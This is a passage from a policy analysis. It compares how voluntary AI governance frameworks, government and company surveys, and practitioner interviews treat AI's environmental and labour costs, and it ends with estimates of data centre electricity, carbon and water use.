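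The unions still have the stronger argument. The guidance already gives practical examples at each step, which the OECD says are not an exhaustive checklist, so adding examples about miners and data workers would have made it little less flexible. Without such examples, a compliance team will probably look for the harms it already knows about.

Raso proposes that frameworks should involve people who disagree with their authors. When drafting its text, the OECD drew on an expert group of more than 100 people, including workers' representatives, and took comments from OECD Watch and TUAC, but both organisations were disappointed with the result. In this case at least, consultation did not give critics control over the text.

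Unusually, the guidance is linked to an outside complaints process. It helps companies follow the OECD's general guidelines for multinational enterprises, and governments that adhere to those guidelines must maintain a National Contact Point, an office that hears complaints about companies. A union or a village near a mine, for example, can bring a case. The office can mediate and publish its conclusions, but it cannot order a company to pay compensation or close a site.

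### Risk management, certification and reporting

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework includes an item on assessing and documenting the environmental impact of training and managing AI models. Its 2024 supplement, the Generative AI Profile, gives engineers more specific tasks than the framework or most AI principles do. It lists environmental impact among 12 risks and suggests that developers measure or estimate the energy and water they use for training, fine-tuning and running models. It also suggests checking whether carbon offsets work, and mentions greenwashing.

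None of the 12 risks is about the labour that goes into AI. Allison-Hope and colleagues add that the original NIST framework did not refer to the main international standards on business and human rights. The US State Department published a supplement in 2024 to fill that gap and later archived it. In July 2025 the US government's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove references to climate change, among other subjects, from the framework, a change that needs no vote in a legislature because the framework is voluntary.

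ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess how its AI systems may affect individuals and societies, and an auditor can check whether the assessment took place. The accompanying guidance lists natural resources and greenhouse gas emissions among the possible effects. The organisation can leave out some of the standard's controls if it justifies the decision.

The G7's Hiroshima Process produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023, and the OECD launched a reporting framework for it in 2025. The code treats the climate crisis mainly as a problem for AI to help solve, but the reporting questionnaire also covers research and investment to reduce environmental and socio-economic risks from AI. A company can answer by describing a research grant without disclosing its own electricity use. The answers are public, but no auditor verifies them.

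### The White House Accord and developers' safety frameworks

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has some of the most elaborate checks of any voluntary framework, but it does not apply them to the environment or labour. President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's term for AI in general. As described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page text has four layers:

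- internal controls on what models can do and whether they behave as intended, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats among other dangers
- an internal team that checks the controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes problems

Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes the signatories' aim of giving the public confidence that the technology is "operating as intended". A data centre may operate as intended and still strain a town's water supply. None of the accord's layers deals with electricity, water, minerals or data work.

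The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) objects that companies can still define the scope of their own oversight.

A narrow scope is defensible in a pact about dangerous capabilities, but it matters more if the Accord becomes the model for legislation. The signatories acknowledge that "it may make sense to codify these steps", and a law that copied the four layers would have the same narrow scope. The political climate also favoured growth. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports the pact alongside Trump's support for more data centres.

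This narrow scope was already common among developers. At the AI Seoul Summit (2024), companies promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models "across the AI lifecycle". The assessments concern what a model can do and how people might use or misuse it, although the phrase could include mines and chip plants. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for such companies, addresses potential catastrophic risks. It has headings for outside assessors and for deciding who is responsible for each risk.

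The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework cover dangers such as biological weapons and AI that speeds up AI research. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also in its 2025 version, concentrates on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons. None of these four leading developers' frontier safety frameworks covers energy, water, minerals or the treatment of data workers.

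Large companies address energy, ecology and labour in documents separate from their responsible AI frameworks. Google, Microsoft and Meta publish environmental reports, as well as supplier codes that cover issues such as working hours and safety. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, by contrast, is built on fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency and accountability.

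Under a frontier safety framework, a company can delay the launch of a model that fails a test. An environmental report usually appears after the company has used the electricity, and it gives nobody a similar power to hold back a model whose training would break an emissions target.

### A framework that names nearly everything

Business in the Community's *Responsible Business in an AI World* (2026) is a strong counterexample to the charge that voluntary frameworks omit environmental and social costs. The British organisation, which promotes responsible business, developed the framework with companies, academics and charities. The environmental chapter covers electricity, water, critical minerals, electronic waste and "labour-intensive processes" in the supply chain. It warns that data centres compete with housing and farming for resources, and that companies that buy cloud services often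 don't know where their data is processed. Another chapter addresses technology-related stress and employees' autonomy, both of which are relevant to algorithmic management.

The framework grades its advice by four levels of maturity: adopting, embedding, leading and transforming. Its environmental chapter recommends 14 actions across these levels. If the retailer with the customer service chatbot starts at the lowest level, it should learn where its data centres are, map its public-facing uses of AI, use a reporting platform for environmental data and raise awareness of human rights risks among suppliers. None of these four actions requires the retailer to act if it discovers that the chatbot runs in a region short of water.

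At the next level, the retailer would add environmental criteria to its purchasing and assess its effects on human rights. Direct advice to use less computing comes only at the third level, along with advice to run tasks when renewable power is plentiful. The last level is advocacy and collaboration. This order is understandable for a small firm, which has to know what it uses before it can use less, but a company can follow half the scheme in good faith without saving any electricity or water.

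Business in the Community expects companies to work towards the next level, but sets no date or target. At the third level, it suggests but does not require audits with charities and suppliers. The environmental chapter is one of four optional "deep dives". The guidance for every business includes checking suppliers' AI for security, fairness and accountability, but none of its recommended actions mentions energy or water.

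The framework gives no company example for the "leading" level of environmental practice and invites readers to submit their own story. Of the four cases it does give, two involve using AI for environmental reporting or risk assessment elsewhere. A third describes how Veolia, a water company, used AI to halve the water use of a data centre in Illinois. That would directly reduce one of the disputed costs, although the framework relies on Veolia's own account.

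Dell, the remaining case, requires relevant suppliers to report on conflict minerals and has outside auditors inspect smelters and refiners. This comes closest to answering the first three of the four questions, since it names a cost, gives suppliers a duty and checks whether they meet it. But US law already requires listed companies to report on certain minerals from central Africa. The best example of responsible sourcing in a voluntary AI framework thus comes from a programme that developed around a binding rule and has little to do with AI ethics.

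Labour gets less attention than minerals. The employment chapter covers AI skills, training and career changes for a company's own staff and local communities, but not the pay of people who label data. The framework's acknowledgements include no trade unions, as one would expect from Raso's argument about participation. Governments take a similar approach to labour in *The AI Prosperity Compact* (G20, 2026), which discusses how AI will affect the workforce.

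### What the comparison shows

| Framework | Costs named | Duty assigned | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation | Energy, emissions, raw materials; labour mainly as jobs and skills | Governments; businesses in general terms | No independent audit; governments evaluate themselves |
| OECD AI Principles | Environmental sustainability and labour rights, in general terms | Governments and everyone active in AI, in general terms | No audit of companies |
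| OECD due diligence guidance | Any harm in principle; critics say it fails to identify these | Each business in the value chain | Complaints through National Contact Points, which cannot give orders |
| NIST framework and Generative AI Profile | Energy, water and emissions; no labour category | Any organisation that adopts them | None required |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Natural resources and emissions, in guidance | The certified organisation | Auditor, for procedures |
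| G7 reporting framework | Environmental and socio-economic risks, broadly | The reporting company | Public answers, without an audit |
| White House Accord | None | None for these costs | None for these costs |
| Business in the Community | Energy, water, minerals and supply-chain labour | Any business that opts in | Audits suggested |

Few voluntary frameworks combine detailed wording with strong checks. The NIST Profile and Business in the Community's framework describe the environmental and social impacts well but rely on organisations to check their own compliance. The White House Accord requires an outside auditor, but that auditor has no reason to examine water use. ISO/IEC 42001 comes closest to combining the two, though its auditor examines the company's procedures and not its resource consumption.

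None of the eight frameworks sets a numerical ceiling on electricity, water or emissions. This is only weak evidence that companies accept rules on efficiency but resist limits on totals, because governments wrote several of the texts and most of the eight avoid numerical limits on other harms as well. A figure in litres also fits awkwardly in a general framework meant for every kind of organisation. Allison-Hope and colleagues suggest that voluntary industry standards suit specific problems such as energy use because they are easier to update than laws. That may be true of methods for measuring a model's energy use, but it is less persuasive for water, since the amount that can safely be taken from a river does not change when a company releases a new model.

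The frameworks are better at addressing whether a project can be rejected. Besides UNESCO's provision against disproportionate harm, the NIST framework includes a decision on whether development or deployment should proceed, and Business in the Community advises leaders to consider where the risks of AI outweigh its benefits. These texts allow for not using AI, but project records would be needed to show how often anyone chooses that option.

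### What reading the texts cannot show

The law may set limits that a voluntary framework omits. A data centre whose owner signed the White House Accord may still need a permit to draw water, and the permit may contain the limit that the Accord lacks. If an inspector enforces that limit, the Accord's omission does not harm local people. A detailed framework, meanwhile, can have little effect if companies don't apply it. Two companies could adopt the NIST Profile, and one might measure every training run while the other only mentioned the Profile on its website.

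The meaning of a text can also depend on documents it refers to. Someone who searched the OECD's guidance for "data labelling" would miss duties that follow from its general rules on suppliers. Recognising those duties requires knowledge of labour and human rights standards that many AI specialists do not have. A reader who relied on a search for "climate" in other frameworks would count promises that AI will help the planet as attention to AI's emissions, but reading whole clauses prevents this mistake.

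Some frameworks are not public. On 9 September 2026, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump to publish the voluntary framework behind a June executive order on reviewing advanced AI systems. The signatories objected to a confidential process. While such a framework remains secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it covers data centres' water use, and they cannot check the conduct of a company that claims to follow it against the text.

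## Surveys of governments and companies, and interviews with practitioners

The wording of a framework is weak evidence of whether anyone follows it. Two large surveys published in 2026, one of governments and one of companies, looked for action and found far more policies than evidence of their use. Environmental and labour costs were among the most neglected subjects. Both surveys relied mainly on public documents, and neither measured whether any cost fell. Several smaller studies interviewed people who build, buy or oversee AI.

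### How the Global Index compares governments

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) compares 135 countries. Researchers in each country answered detailed questionnaires about laws, strategies and guidelines, what the government had done to apply them, and the work of civil-society groups. A separate team reviewed the answers. The data cover only November 2023 to September 2025.

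The index scores each country out of 100, and the average is about 35. These scores are a poor guide to environmental harm. The Democratic Republic of the Congo scores zero for AI policy but about 17 for ethics and sustainability, because that theme also counts civil-society work, the rule of law and low-carbon energy. The country mines most of the world's cobalt, but the index has no indicator for mining.

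The number of countries with each type of framework is more informative than the scores. Adams and colleagues themselves rely mostly on these counts, because a score depends on many choices about what to include and how to weight it.

### Environmental and labour frameworks in 135 countries

Thirty-six countries, or 27 per cent, have a framework that addresses AI's environmental impact. Only six of these frameworks have legal force, and few require developers to measure or report their energy use. Even a precise standard may not limit total electricity use. Viet Nam, for example, limits the electricity a new data centre may draw for each unit that reaches its computers, but a more efficient centre could still use far more in total than the one it replaced.

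Governments have done slightly more about labour, though more of them have frameworks on reskilling and upskilling (72 countries) than on labour protection (39). Labour protection is also one of the slowest-growing subjects in the index, with only 15 countries added since the first edition in 2024.

The labour frameworks mostly deal with software that hires or manages people. Thirty-five countries address discrimination in areas such as hiring, promotion and algorithmic management, and 34 require some transparency about AI used to manage staff. Only four address workers' right to organise and bargain collectively over AI, and they do so for digital platform workers. Someone who labels images for a subcontractor may benefit from these rules if software sets the pace of the job, but the rules seldom mention data work.

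Labour frameworks are also least common in some of the places that supply this labour. Of the countries surveyed, 78 per cent in Europe have one, compared with 5 per cent (two of 39) in Africa, although African workers do a good deal of the world's outsourced labelling and content moderation.

Adams and colleagues counted labour and environmental protections differently, which complicates the comparison. They accepted EU laws, including the AI Act, as evidence of binding labour protection in every member state they surveyed, so EU members probably make up about half of the 39 countries. For environmental impact they looked only for national frameworks, even though the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document energy consumption. The count of six binding environmental frameworks is therefore somewhat low, at least for Europe.

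The larger limitation is that the index covers only frameworks about AI. A country with strict water permits, well-staffed labour inspectorates and no AI strategy would probably score badly. Defenders of voluntary frameworks argue that such general laws already cover AI's environmental and social costs, and the index can't be used to test that claim. It does show that governments have rarely included these costs in their AI policies, but that finding is consistent with both the defenders' and the critics' accounts.

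### What counts as implementation

Adams and colleagues also checked whether governments had acted on their frameworks. They counted one case for each of the index's 17 policy topics on which a country had a framework, so one broad AI strategy could produce several cases. They found evidence of implementation in 55 per cent of all cases and in 46 per cent of those on labour protection. About 18 of the 135 countries therefore had both a framework on labour protection and evidence of implementing it.

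A single relevant government action is enough for a country to count as having done something. Across all topics, the most common actions were training courses and workshops, which 70 countries had held. Only 28 countries had set up an independent oversight body, and 22 had a system for monitoring and evaluating results.

Brazil is one of the better performers on labour. The evidence that it is implementing its framework is a ministry working group on AI and employment and a public hearing on AI and the job market. Both may lead to better rules, but neither changes what a content moderator earns. A country can therefore count as implementing its labour framework long before any worker notices a difference.

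The index may also miss real activity. The researchers needed evidence that anyone could verify, which favours governments that publish a lot. For example, the index would include a seminar advertised by a ministry but miss a labour inspector's unpublicised work to make an outsourcing firm pay its data workers properly.

Governments are also large customers for AI, and could use their contracts to reduce its environmental and social harms. A ministry that buys a chatbot could ask the supplier to report the water used at each data centre, or to pay data workers a minimum rate. Only 26 per cent of countries have any framework for buying AI fairly and accountably, and only 18 per cent require the government to disclose which systems it uses. Without that disclosure, outsiders would struggle to find contracts to examine.

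The index could help test Raso's argument that the people who write a framework influence what it covers. Of the 73 countries with a national AI policy, 37 consulted civil-society organisations during drafting. If Raso is right, those 37 policies should contain more duties on labour and environmental costs than the other 36, after adjusting for differences in wealth and region. The country-level data are public, so researchers could make this comparison.

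### What 2,972 companies disclose

Unlike the index, the AI Company Data Initiative assesses companies, using a questionnaire based on UNESCO's Recommendation. The Thomson Reuters Foundation, the information company's charitable arm, runs the initiative and developed the questionnaire with UNESCO. Their *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) presents results for 2,972 companies in 11 sectors.

Hardly any of these companies filled in the questionnaire. The Foundation gathered their annual reports, sustainability reports, privacy policies and web pages, and a large language model extracted the answers, with instructions to record only those that a document stated explicitly. Analysts spot-checked at least 10 per cent of the sample, but the published method gives no error rate. Companies could correct and add to their entries, and the Foundation thanks 14 for sharing their practices.

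The sample favours large companies and those in sectors where AI poses greater risks to workers. Asian companies make up 43 per cent of it. The percentages therefore describe these companies and are not estimates for business as a whole.

| What companies disclosed | Share | Out of | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% | All 2,972 | 1,300 |
| Board or committee oversight of AI | 40% | All 2,972 | 1,190 |
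| Training or reskilling for AI | 31% | All 2,972 | 920 |
| Any AI impact assessment | 28% | All 2,972 | 836 |
| Policies to limit AI's harm to workers | 14% | All 2,972 | 420 |
| Environmental impact assessment | 11% | Probably all 2,972 | 330 |
| Human rights impact assessment | 7% | Probably all 2,972 | 210 |
| Complaints channel for AI | 2.3% | All 2,972 | 70 |

The table includes the word "probably" because the report's page of key statistics seems to present the 11 and 7 per cent as shares of the 836 companies that do some kind of impact assessment. If so, only about 3 per cent of all companies assess AI's environmental impact and 2 per cent its impact on human rights.

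The main text supports the larger figures, since it describes about eight in nine companies as reporting no environmental assessment. The report's figures for five types of assessment also support them: data protection (18 per cent), privacy (14), environmental (11), human rights (7) and ethical (5). These add up to 55 per cent, so if they were shares of the 836 companies, at least 45 per cent of those companies would have to be doing only some other type, even though the report calls data protection and privacy assessments the most common.

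The Foundation's own publicity adds to the confusion. In *The human cost of the AI governance gap*, Fowler (2026), who directs the Foundation's work on responsible business, gives the 18 and 14 per cent as shares of the companies that do assessments, which may be a mistake. On either reading, only a small minority of companies disclose an environmental assessment, and anyone who quotes the 11 per cent should say what it is a percentage of.

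### Protection for workers

Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO found that most of the 14 per cent of companies with policies to limit harm to workers named several safeguards without explaining how they work, which risks they address or who checks compliance.

The complaints figure also makes companies look better than they are. About a quarter of the 70 or so companies with a channel for AI complaints rely on their general whistleblowing line. An employee could use it to object to a monitoring tool, but whoever takes the call may not know what the tool does.

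Both companies and governments favour training over protection. Companies disclose AI training or reskilling about twice as often as they disclose a policy to limit harm, and countries are nearly twice as likely to have a reskilling framework as a labour protection framework. Training is easier to defend to everyone involved because it helps both employers and employees, whereas a limit on monitoring or a right to contest an automated decision takes some control away from management.

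Disclosure varies widely by region. According to Eco-Business' *Asia demonstrates least transparency on AI safeguards for workers*, only 7 per cent of the 1,279 Asian companies disclosed any such safeguards. The share among the other companies works out to about 19 per cent, so a sample with fewer Asian companies would have produced a higher overall figure.

The survey's questions about workers mainly concern a company's own employees, such as whether they receive training or can complain. The results cover algorithmic management to some extent, but almost nothing about data workers at suppliers. A developer could give good answers to every question about its workforce even if its labelling contractor paid less than a living wage.

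### What silence means

A company's failure to report a practice is easily misread as a failure to carry it out. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO are generally careful about this, and acknowledge that a lack of disclosure does not confirm inaction. Fowler writes that 72 per cent of companies "do not conduct" any AI impact assessment, but the data show only that 72 per cent did not report one.

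The difference between what companies disclose and what they do can be large. Only 15 per cent of the companies publicly say that they use AI in human resources, while McKinsey estimates that 88 per cent of companies used AI in at least one business function during the same period. Some of the remaining 85 per cent very likely use it to screen applicants without saying so. Similarly, Stanford HAI reports that only 11 per cent of businesses have no responsible AI policy, yet more than half of the companies in the Foundation's sample have no published AI strategy. The samples and questions differ, but part of the gap must come from policies that companies do not publish.

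Companies may do things they don't report, and this is more likely for some practices than others. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO found that only 2.7 per cent of companies report having a formal register of their AI models. The share that have one is probably much higher, because a register is an internal inventory that few firms would think to mention in an annual report. By contrast, if large companies had assessed the water and energy their AI uses, many would say so, because they already publish long sustainability reports and have good reason to include work that reflects well on them.

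*New data reveals AI governance gap between policy and practice* (Fowler, 2026) reports that in an earlier round of the same project, covering about 1,000 companies, 97 per cent failed to consider AI's environmental impact when deciding whether to deploy it. Whether companies considered this impact is a narrower question than whether they have ever done an environmental assessment, and it is closer to the question of whether environmental costs can stop a project. But the figure again rests on public documents, which rarely describe how a company reached a decision.

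A second figure from that round changed meaning when it was repeated. Fowler writes that 68 per cent of companies with an AI strategy did not adequately assess its broader effects on society, such as harm to vulnerable groups or to democracy. Context's *In Data*, an article from the Foundation's own newsroom, applies the 68 per cent to all firms. It also illustrates "social impact" with the precarious conditions of data annotators, which are a serious problem, but the figure does not measure how many companies considered them.

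In the earlier round, 76 per cent of companies with an AI strategy reported oversight by management, but only 41 per cent made their AI policies accessible to employees or required staff to acknowledge them. Some of the others may share their policies on an intranet without reporting it publicly. Where staff cannot read a policy, though, that alone is enough to explain the gap between policy and practice.

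### Companies that described their practice

A few companies volunteered more detail to the Foundation. Their accounts are favourable, but they show what is possible. BASF, a chemicals company, agrees each use of AI tools with employee representatives, which gives workers a say before the company introduces a system. Telefónica, a telecommunications company, has built a tool that estimates the carbon footprint of its AI systems, and makes the tool available to the people responsible for each system.

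TELUS, a Canadian technology company, publicly promised not to make AI-generated pictures of Indigenous peoples after its Indigenous advisory council warned that they might repeat stereotypes. Although the promise does not concern energy or labour, it shows that a company can turn down a use of AI when the people affected have a recognised way to object, which residents near data centres and workers at labelling contractors seldom have.

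BASF also tracks the energy use and carbon emissions of its AI through its cloud subscriptions, and considers them negligible beside those of its chemical plants. That is reasonable for BASF, but thousands of cloud customers could honestly conclude the same while the data centres that serve them placed a heavy load on the local grid. If customers are responsible only when AI is a large part of their own footprint, many will never have to act.

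### Interviews about AI's environmental footprint

Surveys of documents can't explain why companies measure so little. *How Do Companies Manage the Environmental Sustainability of AI?* (Sampatsing, Vos and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 11 people from 10 organisations that had adopted AI. The interviews covered their reasons for using it, their efforts to reduce its environmental impact and the influence of two EU laws.

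Nine of the 11 put business efficiency first when they adopted AI and gave the environment little thought. Only one monitored AI's environmental effects, and six reported no steps to reduce them. The others mentioned a few measures, such as choosing smaller models, writing better prompts and not overusing AI.

These interviews help show whether public silence means inaction, because interviewees can describe good work they haven't made public. Most had none to describe. Eleven people are far too few to estimate how common this is, and people who agree to an interview about sustainable AI may well care about it more than their colleagues do, in which case the typical company does even less.

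The results also qualify the expectation, drawn from Meyer and Rowan, that companies will watch their electricity use more closely than the welfare of distant workers. That may be true of companies that run data centres, but the interviewees worked for organisations that had adopted AI, and many such organisations use someone else's computers. They pay for electricity as part of a subscription and may never see a separate figure for it. The retailer with the customer service chatbot is in the same position.

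Only one participant reported any influence from the EU's AI Act. The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, which requires companies to report on their environmental and social impact, had prompted more reporting, mainly in the larger companies. In this small group, the general law on sustainability reporting therefore did more for environmental disclosure than the law written for AI. This gives some support to the defenders' view that environmental costs belong in environmental law, though companies can report these costs without reducing them.

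In nine interviews, specialists who measure AI's footprint disagreed about what the measurements are for, with some favoring efficiency and others frugal AI.

The split can affect what specialists recommend. Suppose two specialists agree that the retailer's new chatbot uses half as much electricity per answer as the old one. One may call this a success and recommend the same change elsewhere. The other may point out that most customers ask about opening hours, which a web page could provide with almost no computation. More accurate measurements would not settle their disagreement, because it is about which uses of AI are worthwhile. Nine people are too few to show which view is more common in the field.

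### Whether responsible AI staff can stop a product

Someone inside the company also needs the power to act on the measurements. Research on this mostly concerns fairness, privacy and similar subjects, so it applies only indirectly to environmental and labour costs. It is still relevant because an employee who cannot delay a product over bias is unlikely to be able to delay one over its water use.

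Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*. Practitioners commonly struggled with a lack of accountability and with incentives that conflicted with responsible AI. Their organisations tended to act only in response to outside pressure, such as bad publicity or new regulation.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed technology company workers whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development. They identified three obstacles. Companies prioritised product launches over ethics. Ethical progress was hard to express in the metrics that companies use to reward people. And frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that the workers relied on to get anything done.

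These workers had to persuade product teams, often without the authority to require changes. Raising a concern was a personal risk, and the risk was greater for people from marginalised backgrounds. Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru is a well-known example, and the interviews suggest that less public conflicts of the same kind are part of the job.

In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 software engineers and other practitioners and interviewed 21. Their concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist. Many could identify a problem but lacked the power to resolve it, even though software engineers are relatively well paid and hard to replace. Their employers' incentives and fear for their jobs held them back. Widder and colleagues conclude that ethics training is not enough, and that workers need collective power to act on what they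 already know.

All three studies predate the current generation of AI systems. Leading developers' frontier safety frameworks now allow a product to be delayed because of dangerous capabilities, but not because of energy, water or data work, so an employee who wants to stop a product for one of those reasons still has to rely on persuasion.

Interviews of this kind are biased, since frustrated employees may be more willing to talk, and a manager might remember the same disputes as reasonable decisions about priorities. Confidentiality agreements and fear of dismissal create a bias in the other direction by keeping some of the worst cases out of research. The studies are therefore only weak evidence of how often staff lose an argument, though they are good evidence of how it can happen.

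### Which claims about decoupling the evidence supports

In both the surveys and the interviews, companies attend to privacy, compliance and business performance well before environmental costs. The most common assessments in the company data concern data protection and privacy, and nine of the 11 adopters interviewed put efficiency first. This supports the argument from scope, which holds that much of the harm falls outside the usual checks. It also makes deliberate deception less necessary as an explanation, because many of these companies make no public claim about AI's environmental impact that their conduct could contradict.

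Ali and colleagues' interviews provide the strongest evidence that practice differs from policy, since participants worked amid policies, practices and outcomes that did not match. The Global Index provides weaker evidence from governments, where its researchers found no visible action in 45 per cent of cases. The company data are the weakest evidence, because a company with a board committee but no published impact assessment may have a private one.

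Meyer and Rowan also expected decoupled organisations to avoid close inspection, and the company data are consistent with this. Only 0.8 per cent of companies report an external advisory board on AI ethics. Nine per cent report controls against bias, and only 2 per cent of those cite a third-party audit, or about five companies in the sample. Some firms may commission audits without publishing the results, but such audits do little for people outside the firm.

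Neither survey can show ethics washing, because neither has evidence of intent. Getting that evidence would take interviews like those Crilly and colleagues used to distinguish deliberate gaps from accidental ones.

The surveys offer some support for the idea that companies take binding rules more seriously than voluntary ones. Only 13 per cent of companies say that they follow a named AI framework, and 53 per cent of those name the EU AI Act, compared with 12 per cent for the NIST framework. Nearly half of the companies that name the Act are based outside the EU. But the companies that name the Act make up only about 7 per cent of the full sample, which is close to the share of interviewees (one in 11) who reported any influence from it. Naming a law is also weak evidence of obeying it, and a company that must comply with the Act anyway loses nothing by saying that it follows it.

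These studies test Bromley and Powell's claim about a gap between means and ends the least, because testing it requires data on results. The surveys come closest on training. Thirty-one per cent of companies report AI training for staff, but only 8 per cent give any figures for participation or results, so most could not show publicly that the training helps. The surveys contain no figures on results for energy, water or the pay of data workers. A company with a board committee, an environmental assessment and well-trained staff could therefore receive the same marks even if its water use had doubled in a year.

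## Measured energy, water and emissions compared with company claims

Electricity figures, chip shipments and sustainability reports can sometimes show what surveys of policies can't, such as whether a company's water use has doubled. The figures AI companies publish for a single text prompt are small and probably about right. But data centres' total electricity use is growing fast, and several of the largest companies have moved further from their climate targets. Outsiders can only estimate how much of the growth comes from AI, because the companies don't report their AI work separately.

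### How much electricity data centres use

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, estimates in *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025. That is about 1.7 per cent of world consumption, which the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) puts at 28,600 TWh. Data centres' use rose by 17 per cent in a year, and the agency expects it to reach 950 TWh by 2030, or around 3 per cent of world demand.

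That is almost the same as the older forecast in the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, in which consumption rose from 415 TWh in 2024 to 945 TWh in 2030. Companies have since announced far more investment, but shortages of memory chips, transformers and grid connections limit how quickly they can build.

Even the figure for 2025 is an estimate, since no authority totals data centres' metered electricity use. The IEA works mainly from server shipments. Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use*, assessed data centres' carbon, water and land footprints for the United Nations University. The press release for their report, UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026), gives 448 TWh for 2025. IANS's *Data center electricity demand to grow nearly 26 pc globally in 2026* (2026) gives 447 TWh for 2025, rising to 565 TWh in 2026. Both 2025 figures are about 8 per cent below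 the IEA's. The UN University's figure for 2030, 945 TWh, is the same as the IEA's older forecast, so it probably shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

### Why AI's share is uncertain

According to the subtitle of the UN University's release, AI's power use in 2030 will be triple that of 650 million people. But the 945 TWh behind this comparison covers all data centres, including those used for purposes other than AI, such as storing photos and processing card payments. The IEA expects AI-focused data centres, which hold large numbers of the specialised chips used to train and run AI models, to use about 465 TWh in 2030, or roughly half the total. It also expects their consumption to more than triple from 2025, which implies that they used about 150 TWh in 2025, or 30 per cent of that year's total.

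*The carbon and water footprints of data centers* (De Vries-Gao, 2025) bases its estimate on the power demand of AI hardware. Earlier research had put that demand at 9.4 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2024 and suggested that it could reach 23 GW by the end of 2025. Over a whole year, 9.4 GW comes to 82 TWh (17 per cent of the IEA's total for 2025) and 23 GW to 201 TWh (42 per cent). The low figure assumes that demand did not grow during 2025, and the high figure assumes that December's hardware was already running in January. Steady growth in demand between the two levels would give about 142 TWh, close to the IEA's implied 150. The agreement is reassuring, although both estimates rely on data about chip supply and on assumptions about how heavily the chips are used.

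Researchers estimate AI's energy use from chip counts because companies disclose so little. De Vries-Gao checked the latest environmental reports of 11 technology companies in October 2025 and found no figures for AI alone. Only Apple, Google and Meta reported their data centres' electricity use separately. Amazon did not disclose its total electricity use, and ByteDance and CoreWeave published no environmental reports. Google, Microsoft and Meta linked rising electricity use to AI, but none reported how much of the rise was due to AI.

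It is also unclear which data center work counts as AI. One building may train a language model, rank advertisements and host a bank's website, and companies used AI to rank advertisements long before chatbots. Still, operators charge customers for time on AI chips, so they could probably give at least a rough split of energy, water and emissions between AI and other work.

### Carbon and water

Reports by the Chinese companies Baidu and Tencent imply emissions of about 0.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour of electricity, nearly twice the 0.32 to 0.35 tonnes for the American companies in de Vries-Gao's comparison. Using a world average of about 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour for data centres, de Vries-Gao estimates that AI may have caused emissions of between 32.6 and 79.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025.

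Forecasts for all data centres disagree more about emissions than about electricity. The IEA expects emissions of around 350 million tonnes in 2035, or about 2 per cent of the electricity sector's total. The UN University expects 399 million tonnes in 2030. Its figures imply about 0.42 tonnes per megawatt-hour, slightly more than the 2024 average. The UN University either assumes that grids will not get cleaner or counts more of the emissions behind the electricity, such as those from building power stations.

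Estimates of water use differ far more. Dividing each total by the electricity that goes with it shows why they are hard to compare.

| Estimate | What it covers | Water, in litres | Litres per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, as cited by de Vries-Gao | All data centres, 2023 | 560 billion | About 1.5 |
| De Vries-Gao | AI only, 2025 | 312.5 to 764.6 billion | 3.8 |
| UN University, from UNRIC | All data centres, 2030 | 9.3 trillion | 9.8 |

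Data centres' water use rises almost seventeenfold in seven years between the first and last rows, mostly because of differences in method. A power station can consume less than a litre or thousands of litres for each kilowatt-hour, depending on its type and location. Reservoirs behind dams, for example, lose a great deal of water to evaporation, and the result depends heavily on whether analysts attribute that loss to the electricity.

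The Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026) describes work by Gianluca Guidi and Francesca Dominici at Harvard, who treat the water used to cool a data centre and the water used to generate its power as separate problems. Cooling usually draws on the local supply, while the power station may be on a different river. Meta, the only company in de Vries-Gao's comparison that reports both, consumed about 3.1 billion litres directly in 2024 and 72 billion, 23 times as much, through its electricity. A company that promises to return more water than its data centres consume, but counts only cooling water, may leave out most of its footprint. A town with a falling water table still has good reason to care more about the cooling water.

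Cutting carbon can increase the use of water and land. In the UN University's comparison, replacing coal power with bioenergy reduces carbon by 70 per cent on average, but multiplies the water footprint by more than 30 and the land footprint by 100. Bioenergy is an extreme case, since crops need fields and rain. Wind turbines and solar panels use very little water, so the comparison is a better reason to report water and carbon together than to oppose renewable power in general.

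### What a figure for one prompt includes

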